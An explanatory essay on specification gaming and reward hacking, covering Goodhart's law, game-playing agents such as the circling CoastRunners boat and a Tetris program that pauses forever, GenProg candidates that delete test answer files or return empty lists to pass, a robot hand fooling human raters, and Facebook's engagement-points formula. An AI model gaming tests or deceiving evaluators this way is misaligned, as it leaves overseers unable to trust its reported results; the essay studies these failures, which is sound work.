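# Specification gaming in systems whose objective and mechanism were known

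## What it means to know a system's objective and mechanism

Specification gaming happens when an automated system meets the literal objective its designers wrote down but misses the outcome they wanted. Artificial intelligence researchers also call it reward hacking, though the pattern is older than computers and occurs in schools, hospitals and central banks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

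The Lego arm's designers knew the reward because they had written it. They also knew that the program learned by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which it comes to favour whatever actions bring the most reward. But they hadn't ruled out flipping the block. Much of the worry about automated systems concerns the opposite situation, in which nobody knows what a system's objective is or how it works. The Lego arm, and more serious cases like it, raise the question of whether a system must be opaque, or have a hidden goal, before it optimises for something harmful.

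### Goals, proxies and pressure

The *true goal* of a system is what its designers, or the people it affects, want from it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the system has to increase instead. When a company orders yearly safety training, the true goal is a workforce that understands safety, and the proxy is attendance. Rudner and Toner (2021) use workplace training as an example in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, and they expect employees to sit through a session and mostly ignore it. They argue that proxies are hard to avoid in machine learning because the usual methods require an objective function, a formula that scores how well a model is doing, and this formula is nearly always simpler than the true goal.

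The definition of the true goal mentions two groups of people, and they can want different things. A system may serve its owners perfectly and still hurt everyone else. Rudner and Toner distinguish this from a badly chosen proxy, since a well-specified objective can also cause harm if the designer is malicious or indifferent. The distinction matters because a company is more comfortable admitting that its measure was flawed than that it didn't care about the harm.

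*Specification gaming* means exploiting the gap between a proxy and the true goal. Krakovna and colleagues give the everyday example of a student who copies a classmate's homework, gets the marks and learns nothing. The best-known example from AI research is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the true goal once it becomes the target. The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in 1975. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats his warning that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when people start relying on it to control something. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central banking blog, describes how central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and steered by whichever measure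 of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had picked. The same account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities in 1997 (quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*). For example, according to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, when British hospital managers had to show that emergency patients waited no more than four hours, some kept patients in ambulance queues until they were sure of meeting the limit, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

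Neither wording implies that the true goal gets worse. A measure can become useless while the thing it measured stays the same. Optimizing a proxy may help the true goal, leave it unchanged or harm it. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that tries to distinguish the helpful cases from the harmful ones.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a person or system optimises for a proxy. A teacher who spends the whole year on past exam papers applies more of it than one who spends an afternoon on them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on the power directed at the proxy. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A flawed objective can therefore look sound for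 years and then fail after an upgrade, even though the objective itself hasn't changed.

### Four levels of understanding

"We know how the system works" can mean several different things, and it helps to pull them apart.

1. The objective: which quantity the system pushes up or down.
2. The procedure: the steps by which it pursues that quantity, such as a sorting rule or a method of training.
3. The learned parameters: whether anyone can read the numbers that training has set, and say what each does to the output.
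4. The consequences: what will happen once the system runs in the world, among people who may respond to it.

A system is opaque when its objective, procedure or parameters are unknown. Failing to foresee its consequences doesn't make it opaque. If it did, every accident would involve an opaque system by definition.

A thermostat's objective is to hold the temperature at its sensor at, say, 20 degrees, and its procedure is to switch the heating on below that and off above it. It has no learned parameters. Yet if a builder mounts it over a radiator, it will switch the heating off while the bedrooms are still cold, even if the owner understands the device completely.

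A linear score multiplies each fact about a person by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results, as a lender might do with income and years at the same address. The coefficients are learned parameters, but anybody can read them. Hennessy and Goodhart model what happens when the people being scored can read them too. A statistician fits the score to honest past data and publishes it, and new applicants then alter their inputs, at a cost, to raise their scores. Suppose that an input has a positive coefficient *β* and that shifting it by an amount *a* costs the applicant *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how hard the input is to fake. The applicant's net gain, *βa* − *ca*²/2, is largest when *a* = *β*/*c*. That shift raises the score by *β*²/*c* although nothing real has changed. If *c* = 4, the score rises by one point when *β* = 2 and by four points when *β* = 4. Other things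 being equal, people therefore distort the inputs with the largest coefficients most.

The statistician in this model can fix the problem because she knows what manipulation costs. She can work out how far everyone will shift and subtract the total from the score's constant term, which makes her predictions as good as they were on honest data. The applicants still manipulate, at a cost of *β*²/2*c* each per input, but gain nothing by it. They continue because the score is already adjusted for the distortion, so an honest applicant would score too low. The correction depends on knowing how people will behave. Readable coefficients were not enough to prevent the naive score from going wrong, and they helped the applicants, who needed to know which inputs to inflate. The result is theoretical and assumes that the statistician knows the costs exactly. Hennessy and Goodhart point to earlier work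 by Frankel and Kartik, in which differences between people prevent a complete correction.

Engineers choose the objective of a neural-network ranker, such as one that orders posts on a social media feed. The objective might be the predicted chance of a click. They also know the procedure. Training gradually adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its predictions improve, and the program then sorts posts by predicted score. But the network may have millions of parameters, and an engineer usually can't tell what any one of them does, whereas a lender can tell what the coefficient on income does.

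People can easily overrate how much they would have learned from the missing level. Rudner and Toner describe a tool at Amazon that learned to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the CVs of people the company had already hired. After several months, engineers found that it gave lower ratings to CVs containing words such as "women's". (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.) Reading the parameters, had that been possible, might have exposed this sooner, but so might examining the objective closely. One can work out from the objective alone that a tool that rates applicants by their resemblance to past hires will reproduce any imbalance in past hiring.

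### What one counterexample can settle

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system must be opaque before it optimises for something harmful. In a clear counterexample, the designers knew the objective and the procedure, the parameters were readable (or absent), and the harm came from pursuit of the objective rather than from a malfunction. A neural-network ranker doesn't qualify, because nobody could read its parameters. It can still be evidence against the separate claim that harm requires a hidden goal, provided the harm follows from the objective its engineers wrote down.

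There is some theoretical reason to expect such exceptions. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "causal" Goodhart effect, in which acting on a relationship changes it. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and make the model wrong. They note that this can happen without uncertainty or a mistaken understanding of the original relationship, and that a simple lack of foresight can be the cause. The planner may therefore know the objective and the mechanism but fail to foresee the consequences.

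Cases of lung cancer in non-smokers are not evidence against the finding that smoking makes the disease far more likely. Similarly, a harmful system that everyone could read doesn't show whether opacity makes harm more frequent, more severe or slower to come to light. Answering that would require comparing readable and unreadable systems that had similar proxies and were under similar pressure. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, but they drew on existing lists and volunteers' contributions, so the count can't be used to estimate rates. There is probably also a bias towards readable systems, since a harm is easier to trace to a formula when the formula is public.

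### Bugs and wrongly learned goals

Two other kinds of failure look like specification gaming from the outside. One is the ordinary bug, where the program doesn't do what its designers specified. If a company decides to show the highest-scoring posts first but a coding error puts the lowest-scoring ones first, making the code match the decision fixes the problem. In specification gaming, the code already matches the specification. An engineer could check every line of the Lego program against the written reward and find no error.

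The border between specification gaming and an ordinary bug isn't perfectly sharp. Krakovna and colleagues include a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator's physics. The robot's learning program worked as written, but its programmers had assumed, probably without noticing, that the simulator was sound. It seems fair to count this as specification gaming in which the loophole was a bug.

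The other problem that resembles specification gaming is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the objective is right but the system learns something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, with a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin in training, and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin itself. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

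*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, losing reward at each mistake. Standing still would have scored about zero. The paper distinguishes this from plain incompetence, such as when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck and did nothing coherent. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that the system be capable of the intended task and behave consistently with a different one. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or desire anything, and "hidden goal" is best read in that modest sense.

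Designers can usually distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by checking their own score. The score is high in specification gaming even though the true goal suffers, but it falls in goal misgeneralisation once conditions change, so anyone still measuring it can see that something is wrong. Specification gaming calls for a better measure, and goal misgeneralisation for more varied training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or close to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats the two as separate routes to misaligned behaviour, which can occur together and either of which is enough alone. The difference matters a good deal here because the written objective is a poor guide to the behaviour of an agent that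 has learned the wrong goal, and being unable to read the agent's parameters is plausibly most harmful in that case.

### Five questions for each case

For any planned use of machine learning, Rudner and Toner suggest asking what the objective is and what perverse behaviour optimising it could encourage. These two questions are not enough when a system has already done harm.

1. What did the designers know beforehand? They may have understood the objective and the procedure and had no idea of the consequences, or they may have had a warning and gone ahead.
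2. What did the system optimise? The answer has to be the formula as it actually ran, which can differ from the description its owners gave in public.
3. Which parts of the true goal were missing from the measure?
4. Who noticed? Staff who could read the code, outside auditors with only the outputs, and the people harmed are in very different positions, and which of them noticed first says something about what readability was worth.
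5. How did they correct it? They might change the measure, push it less hard, put limits around it or switch the system off. If changing the measure alone made the harm go away, that is good evidence that the measure was the cause.

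## Game-playing agents that scored points without doing the task

The boat that circled for points was racing in the video game CoastRunners. In 2016, OpenAI was using this and other games to measure how well reinforcement learning agents could learn to race. Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that players score by hitting targets along the route, and that the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

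The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to return just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

The researchers knew the objective, because they used the game's score as the reward, and they knew how the training worked. They probably couldn't have interpreted the agent's parameters. OpenAI calls it only an "RL agent" in its post, but agents that learned games like this in 2016 were nearly always neural networks. As with a neural-network ranker, the boat's behavior is therefore evidence only that specification gaming doesn't require a hidden goal, since the score fully explains the circling.

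Whether the boat failed depends on what one wanted from it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher testing learning algorithms has reason to be pleased by a loophole, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach its objective. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, and anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have thought that the agent raced better than people.

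### Programs that anyone could read

Older, simpler programs did much the same thing, and their mechanisms were easier to inspect. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their method, Sarsa(λ), keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. In its simplest form, it stores those estimates in a table that anyone can print and read.

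An agent that moves at random may take a very long time to reach a distant goal even once, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Randløv and Alstrøm addressed this with *reward shaping*, a technique from behavioural psychology that gives small rewards along the way. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it", according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

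To see why circling was rewarded, suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gains on a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, which earns about 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points once. The circling agent passes that total on its seventeenth lap and can keep circling. We can work this out from the reward without looking inside the agent.

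*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games without using a neural network. The paper was published on 1 April in the proceedings of a joke conference, with a disclaimer that the work was real. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games tend to keep the player's score, remaining lives and similar values at fixed addresses. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these numbers go up.

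His program first takes a short sample of a person's play and finds the memory addresses whose values generally rise. It ranks these addresses by importance and compares two moments of play the way a dictionary orders words, using a later byte only to break a tie between earlier ones. Moving from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2 therefore counts as progress, although the level number drops. To play, the program keeps about forty candidate sequences of button presses, mostly copied from sequences the person often used, and tests them on a simulated console. It plays the ten frames (a sixth of a second) of input that lead to the best-scoring memory states, then repeats the search.

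This worked well on the first level of Super Mario Bros. but terribly on Tetris, where the player packs falling blocks into complete lines. The program stacked the blocks badly and completed no lines. Murphy thinks this may be because placing a block immediately earns a few points. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

Murphy had seen something similar in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising sequence of moves. He explained that a paused game probably still looks like modest progress, because some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep rising. The same explanation probably applies to Tetris, since the objectives the program learned from it seemed to include frame counters. The program could pause only because the person it copied had used the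 same button to get through the menus.

Murphy also had a warning while he was tuning the program on Super Mario Bros., when "press no buttons" sometimes displaced every other move. He traced this to the same counters and music byte, and limited how much weight any one move could gain. That fixed the waiting but left the counters in the objective, and the program still exploited them by pausing.

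Anyone could read the objective in this case, but they would learn little from it. One of the lists for Super Mario Bros. consists of 43 memory addresses, and Murphy could only guess that some of them were timers. He also found that he had been weighting the objectives wrongly, and fixing the mistake improved the play enormously. This was an ordinary bug, not gaming, but he noticed it only when he had to describe the code for the paper, even though he had written the code himself.

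Some of the clearest cases involve programs generated by other programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed software. A computer makes random changes to a population of candidates, scores each one with a formula called a *fitness function*, and lets the high scorers produce more offspring. One such system, GenProg, repairs faulty software, and its fitness function counts the tests a candidate passes.

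Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In other experiments, the tests compared each candidate program's output with correct answers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the test code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. When researchers in another project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

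GenProg comes close to a clean counterexample to the claim about opacity, except that nobody was harmed. The objective was to pass the tests, the procedure was to vary and select programs, and the product was source code with no learned numbers in it. Any programmer can see that a function that always returns an empty list doesn't sort. In the case of the deleted files, the researchers looked at the programs because many perfect scores had suddenly appeared, and they saw that the programs were broken. Being able to read the code helped them find the cause once they were suspicious.

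### When a loop is worth more than finishing

The circling boat and the circling bicycle share a structure, and a short calculation shows when it becomes a problem. Reinforcement learning agents usually give less weight to later rewards. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its undiscounted value, and a reward two steps away counts for about 98%.

Take an invented racing game in which the finish is 20 steps away and pays 100 points. Finishing is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8 points now. Suppose there is also a loop that takes 5 steps, returns the agent to where it began and pays *r* points each time round. Looping for ever is worth

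*r*(*γ*⁵ + *γ*¹⁰ + *γ*¹⁵ + …) = *rγ*⁵/(1 − *γ*⁵) ≈ 19.4*r*.

Looping therefore beats finishing when *r* is greater than 81.8/19.4, or about 4.2, so an agent does better by repeating a loop worth 5 points than by crossing a finish line worth 100.

A reward that small can matter because one lap delays the finish by only five steps. The delay cuts the present value of finishing from 81.8 to 77.8, a loss of 4 points. If the lap's reward, after a small discount, is more than 4 points, the agent does better to go round once before finishing. After the lap, it is back where it started and faces the same choice, so an agent that always picks the best option will keep going round and never finish.

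The threshold depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives to the future:

| Discount factor | Value now of finishing | Value now of looping | Looping wins when *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.44*r* | 8.4 |
| 0.99 | 81.8 | 19.4*r* | 4.2 |
| 0.999 | 98.0 | 199*r* | 0.49 |

In this game, raising the discount factor makes the problem worse. A designer might raise it so that the agent gives more weight to a distant finish line, but the agent then also gives more weight to all the later laps.

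A time limit does not necessarily stop an agent from looping for points. If the game stops after 100 steps and each lap earns 5 points, the best plan is to loop for 80 steps and then finish the race on the last step. A designer who checked only whether the agent reached the finish line would miss the looping.

Anyone who has thought of the loop can do this sum before training begins. The wording of the bicycle reward is enough to suggest one. To think of the CoastRunners loop, somebody would have had to know that the targets reappear, how long they take, and that three of them stand close together in a lagoon. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. They also cite a well-known result in computer science that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict without running them. A designer may therefore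 understand every line of a system and still have no better way to find its loops than to run it.

### A bonus that no loop can profit from

A designer can give an agent hints without creating this kind of loop. Klassen uses a toy example with four squares in a row leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step between squares and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent can pace back and forth forever, gaining 1 point every two steps. The designer can fix this by subtracting a further 3 points for every step back. Pacing then loses 2 points per round trip, as it did before the bonus was added.

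Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule and traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that break it. The designer gives every state *s* (every situation that the agent can be in) a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state *s* to a state *s*′, it receives a bonus of

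*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The potential is like height on a hill, where the agent gains points by climbing and loses them on the way back down.

The bonuses along any route mostly cancel out. If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first step contributes *γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The next step comes one period later, so it contributes *γ* times its bonus, which is *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − *γ*Φ(*s*₁). The two terms in Φ(*s*₁) disappear. Mathematicians call a sum like this telescoping. After *T* steps all that remains is

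*γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀),

which depends on where the agent began, where it ended up and how long it took, but not on the route.

In the racing game, suppose the agent starts at a potential of 10, the finish has a potential of 0, and the loop passes through states with potentials of 11, 12, 13 and 14 before dropping back to 10. A bonus that rewarded each climb and ignored the drop would give the agent 4 points a lap. With the formula above and a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses add up to −0.49 over one lap and −10 over endless laps. Going to the finish also gives a total bonus of −10. Shaping subtracts 10 points from both plans, so it can't change which is better.

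Klassen's slides give the general proof. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding the bonus changes this to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so whichever action was best before is still best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. A poorly chosen potential Φ may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

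Designers have little room to use other formulas. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use a looser bonus safely, and Randløv and Alstrøm presumably thought theirs was safe.

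### When the base reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even when that reward is wrong. The best way to exploit a flawed reward therefore remains the best policy after shaping. GenProg's tests gave full marks to an empty list, and adding any potential-based bonus to them would leave the empty list among the best answers. Murphy's objective, which rewarded rising bytes, has the same problem. Later work on "unhackable" rewards suggests that a simplified base reward rarely comes with a comparable guarantee.

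CoastRunners could be an example of either a faulty shaping reward or a faulty base reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. On their reading, the real reward is for finishing the race quickly, the targets were only meant to guide the agent towards that, and the 1999 formula would have removed the gain from circling. But OpenAI describes no separate reward for finishing. Its agent learned from the score, which came from the targets. If the score is the base reward, circling in the lagoon will remain the best strategy whatever potential-based bonus is added.

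OpenAI's description seems closer to what happened, although Krakovna and colleagues are right about what the designers should have wanted. The theorem can't settle the matter, because it assumes that the base reward and the bonus have already been separated. To make that division, someone has to decide what the agent is ultimately for and specify it correctly, which was the original difficulty.

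OpenAI suggested other remedies that replace the base reward instead of protecting it. The agent could imitate human players, the vast majority of whom try to finish the course. People could rate its attempts, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many racing games and learn a common-sense idea of what they reward. OpenAI admitted that these methods may also have faults. An agent that learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it is serious. Human ratings can go wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to the human judge to be holding it.

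### Harmless and quickly fixed

One could argue that these failures matter little, because the programs hurt nobody and the researchers generally noticed the problem and fixed it. OpenAI called the boat's behavior "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game".

These cases show that a program with a known objective and a readable mechanism can score very well while failing completely at its task. They don't show that such a program can do serious damage in the world, so it would be a mistake to cite a paused game of Tetris as evidence of that.

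But the programs were harmless mainly because of where they ran. In 1997 Robert Feldt, one of the contributors to Lehman and colleagues' collection, was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to be hard, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once. They braked with such force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator scored zero force as a perfectly gentle landing. On a real ship, the same software would presumably have torn the aircraft apart, but Feldt tested it in a simulator and distrusted a result that looked too good. As with the simulated robot that slid along the ground, the loophole was a bug in the simulator.

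The claim that these failures were quickly fixed is only partly true. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, which suggests that the measure was the cause. In other cases the first fix failed. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move at all, so he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. By this score, some very tall creatures jumped nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air without jumping.

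Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

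William Punch and a team of physicists were searching for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy formula that the physicists had vetted. The search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the formula, but the next search broke a different physical law, and the group gave up and ended the collaboration. The physicists were experts who knew the formula well, yet they couldn't list everything it failed to rule out.

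These stories can't show how often repairs succeed, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of them from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers may be more willing to submit a story that ends well. The stories do show why repairs were easy when they worked. The researchers could see the whole outcome by watching a short video or running a program by hand, and they could change the score and start again the same afternoon without burdening anyone else. They also had no reason to prefer the high score to the task itself, as with OpenAI's boat, where nobody at the company gained anything from it going in circles.

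Readable code provides none of those advantages. Developers today can watch their agents closely, and some agents cheat on tests anyway. A company that deploys a system to the public is in a worse position than Krcah was with his toppling poles, because it can't watch most of what happens, its users suffer the consequences of each failed attempt, and it may be making money from the score.

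## Facebook's points formula for meaningful social interactions

Unlike OpenAI with its racing boat, Facebook (now Meta) stood to make money from the score its system optimised. In January 2018, it began to rank posts in its News Feed, the personalised list that people see when they open the site, by a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. This measure gave points for likes, comments and other responses. People spent most of their time on Facebook in the feed, and the company made nearly all its money by selling their attention to advertisers.

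Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Individual employees wrote these memos and notes, and journalists chose which ones to report. The documents are good evidence of what people inside the company knew, but weaker evidence of how much harm the feed did.

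### Why Facebook changed the measure

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had found that passively watching video and other media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that he told users he expected them to spend less time on the site but find that time more valuable. Training videos and memos gave employees a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline never really worked out its cause.

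Both reasons could be sincere. The true goal, as Zuckerberg described it, was worthwhile contact between friends and family, but the company also needed people to keep responding to posts. A count of responses directly measures whether people keep responding, but it measures worthwhile contact only if people value the responses they get.

### How the points worked

In a note dated 21 December 2017, Facebook's staff said they had "a little over one month" to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. According to Metz's 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what people valued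 and partly what kept them posting. For example, many users said they cared little about having their posts reshared, but a reshare still earned at least five times as many points as a like.

The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

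(Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different values for invitations.) A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Under the definition, a comment's content didn't affect whether it counted as significant. "You're a liar and everyone knows it" is long enough to count, but "Lovely photo, Anna" is too short.

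The feed had to rank posts before anyone responded to them, so it used predictions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes software that could use more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely each post was to produce each kind of engagement. The software combined the weighted predictions with other factors to score each post in each person's feed, then sorted the posts by score. Engineers could read and change the weights, but a system with that many signals is hard to follow in detail. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a document in which an employee laments a discontinued internal tool that had helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did.

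Take two invented posts. One is a friend's holiday photograph, which most people would like and scroll past. The other is a stranger's insulting post about politics, which people would argue about. Suppose the software predicts the following responses from every thousand people who see each post:

| Response | Photograph | Points | Quarrel | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
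| Emoji reactions | 4 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 180 | | 1,310 |

If the friend's interactions count in full and the quarrel is entirely between strangers, the quarrel's score falls to 0.3 × 1,310, or 393. The quarrel still scores more than twice as many points as the photograph, even though the photograph gets more responses (106 against 70) and nearly all of them are friendly. A stranger's angry comment is still worth nine points, as much as nine likes from friends, although the discount for strangers was meant to favour friends and family.

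A real post shows the same pattern. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all those comments were significant and came from strangers, they would earn as many points as 144,000 likes from friends. Peretti had a motive to complain because BuzzFeed was losing traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists also raised his point in a memo.

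### What Facebook knew, and when

In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting emoji reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with more "controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). The same employee worried about spam and abuse, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." They needed only the weights and some idea of what makes people react to see the problem, not the parameters of the prediction software.

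Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, within months of the formula's introduction, and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In a research memo that November, an employee reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

Political parties had also noticed the effects of the new ranking, two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The formula changed the posts it was supposed to rank, much as the windmills in Manheim and Garrabrant's example slow the wind. The Polish team was well placed to know how its posts had changed, but its figure is still only a claim,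 since parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negativity.

Outside research supports part of this. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents were particularly likely to draw comments and angry reactions, both of which MSI rewarded. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares three changes to the feed and finds that the January 2018 update changed what people saw the most, with an immediate and lasting effect on the share of political posts. It suggests that political content survived the cuts to posts from public pages because it starts discussions. But outsiders can't easily tell which weight caused which result. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) concludes that working out how the weights affected the spread of low-quality news would require more detailed information.

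Facebook did have that information. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus trace what the company then did with the weight:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
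| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

Facebook first cut the weight of emotional reactions before the 2019 finding, and it treated them all alike. In April 2019, the company added a way to demote posts that drew an unusual share of angry reactions, though it isn't clear how widely it was used. By July, staff were proposing to count some reactions no more than a like, or not at all. The company rejected a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, because Facebook preferred not to treat one emotion differently from another. Staff raised the idea again later that year, and the company again left the weights unchanged.

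In July 2020, Facebook employees chose zero over 0.5 after asking the communications team which value would be easier to defend in public, according to a document Metz quotes.

Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the angry weight was set to zero. One internal document recorded no effect on how active people were. This is some of the best evidence that the measure was at fault, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the angry weight. Facebook adjusted other weights at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. In the invented example, removing the angry points lowers the quarrel's score only from 393 to 363, still well above the photograph's.

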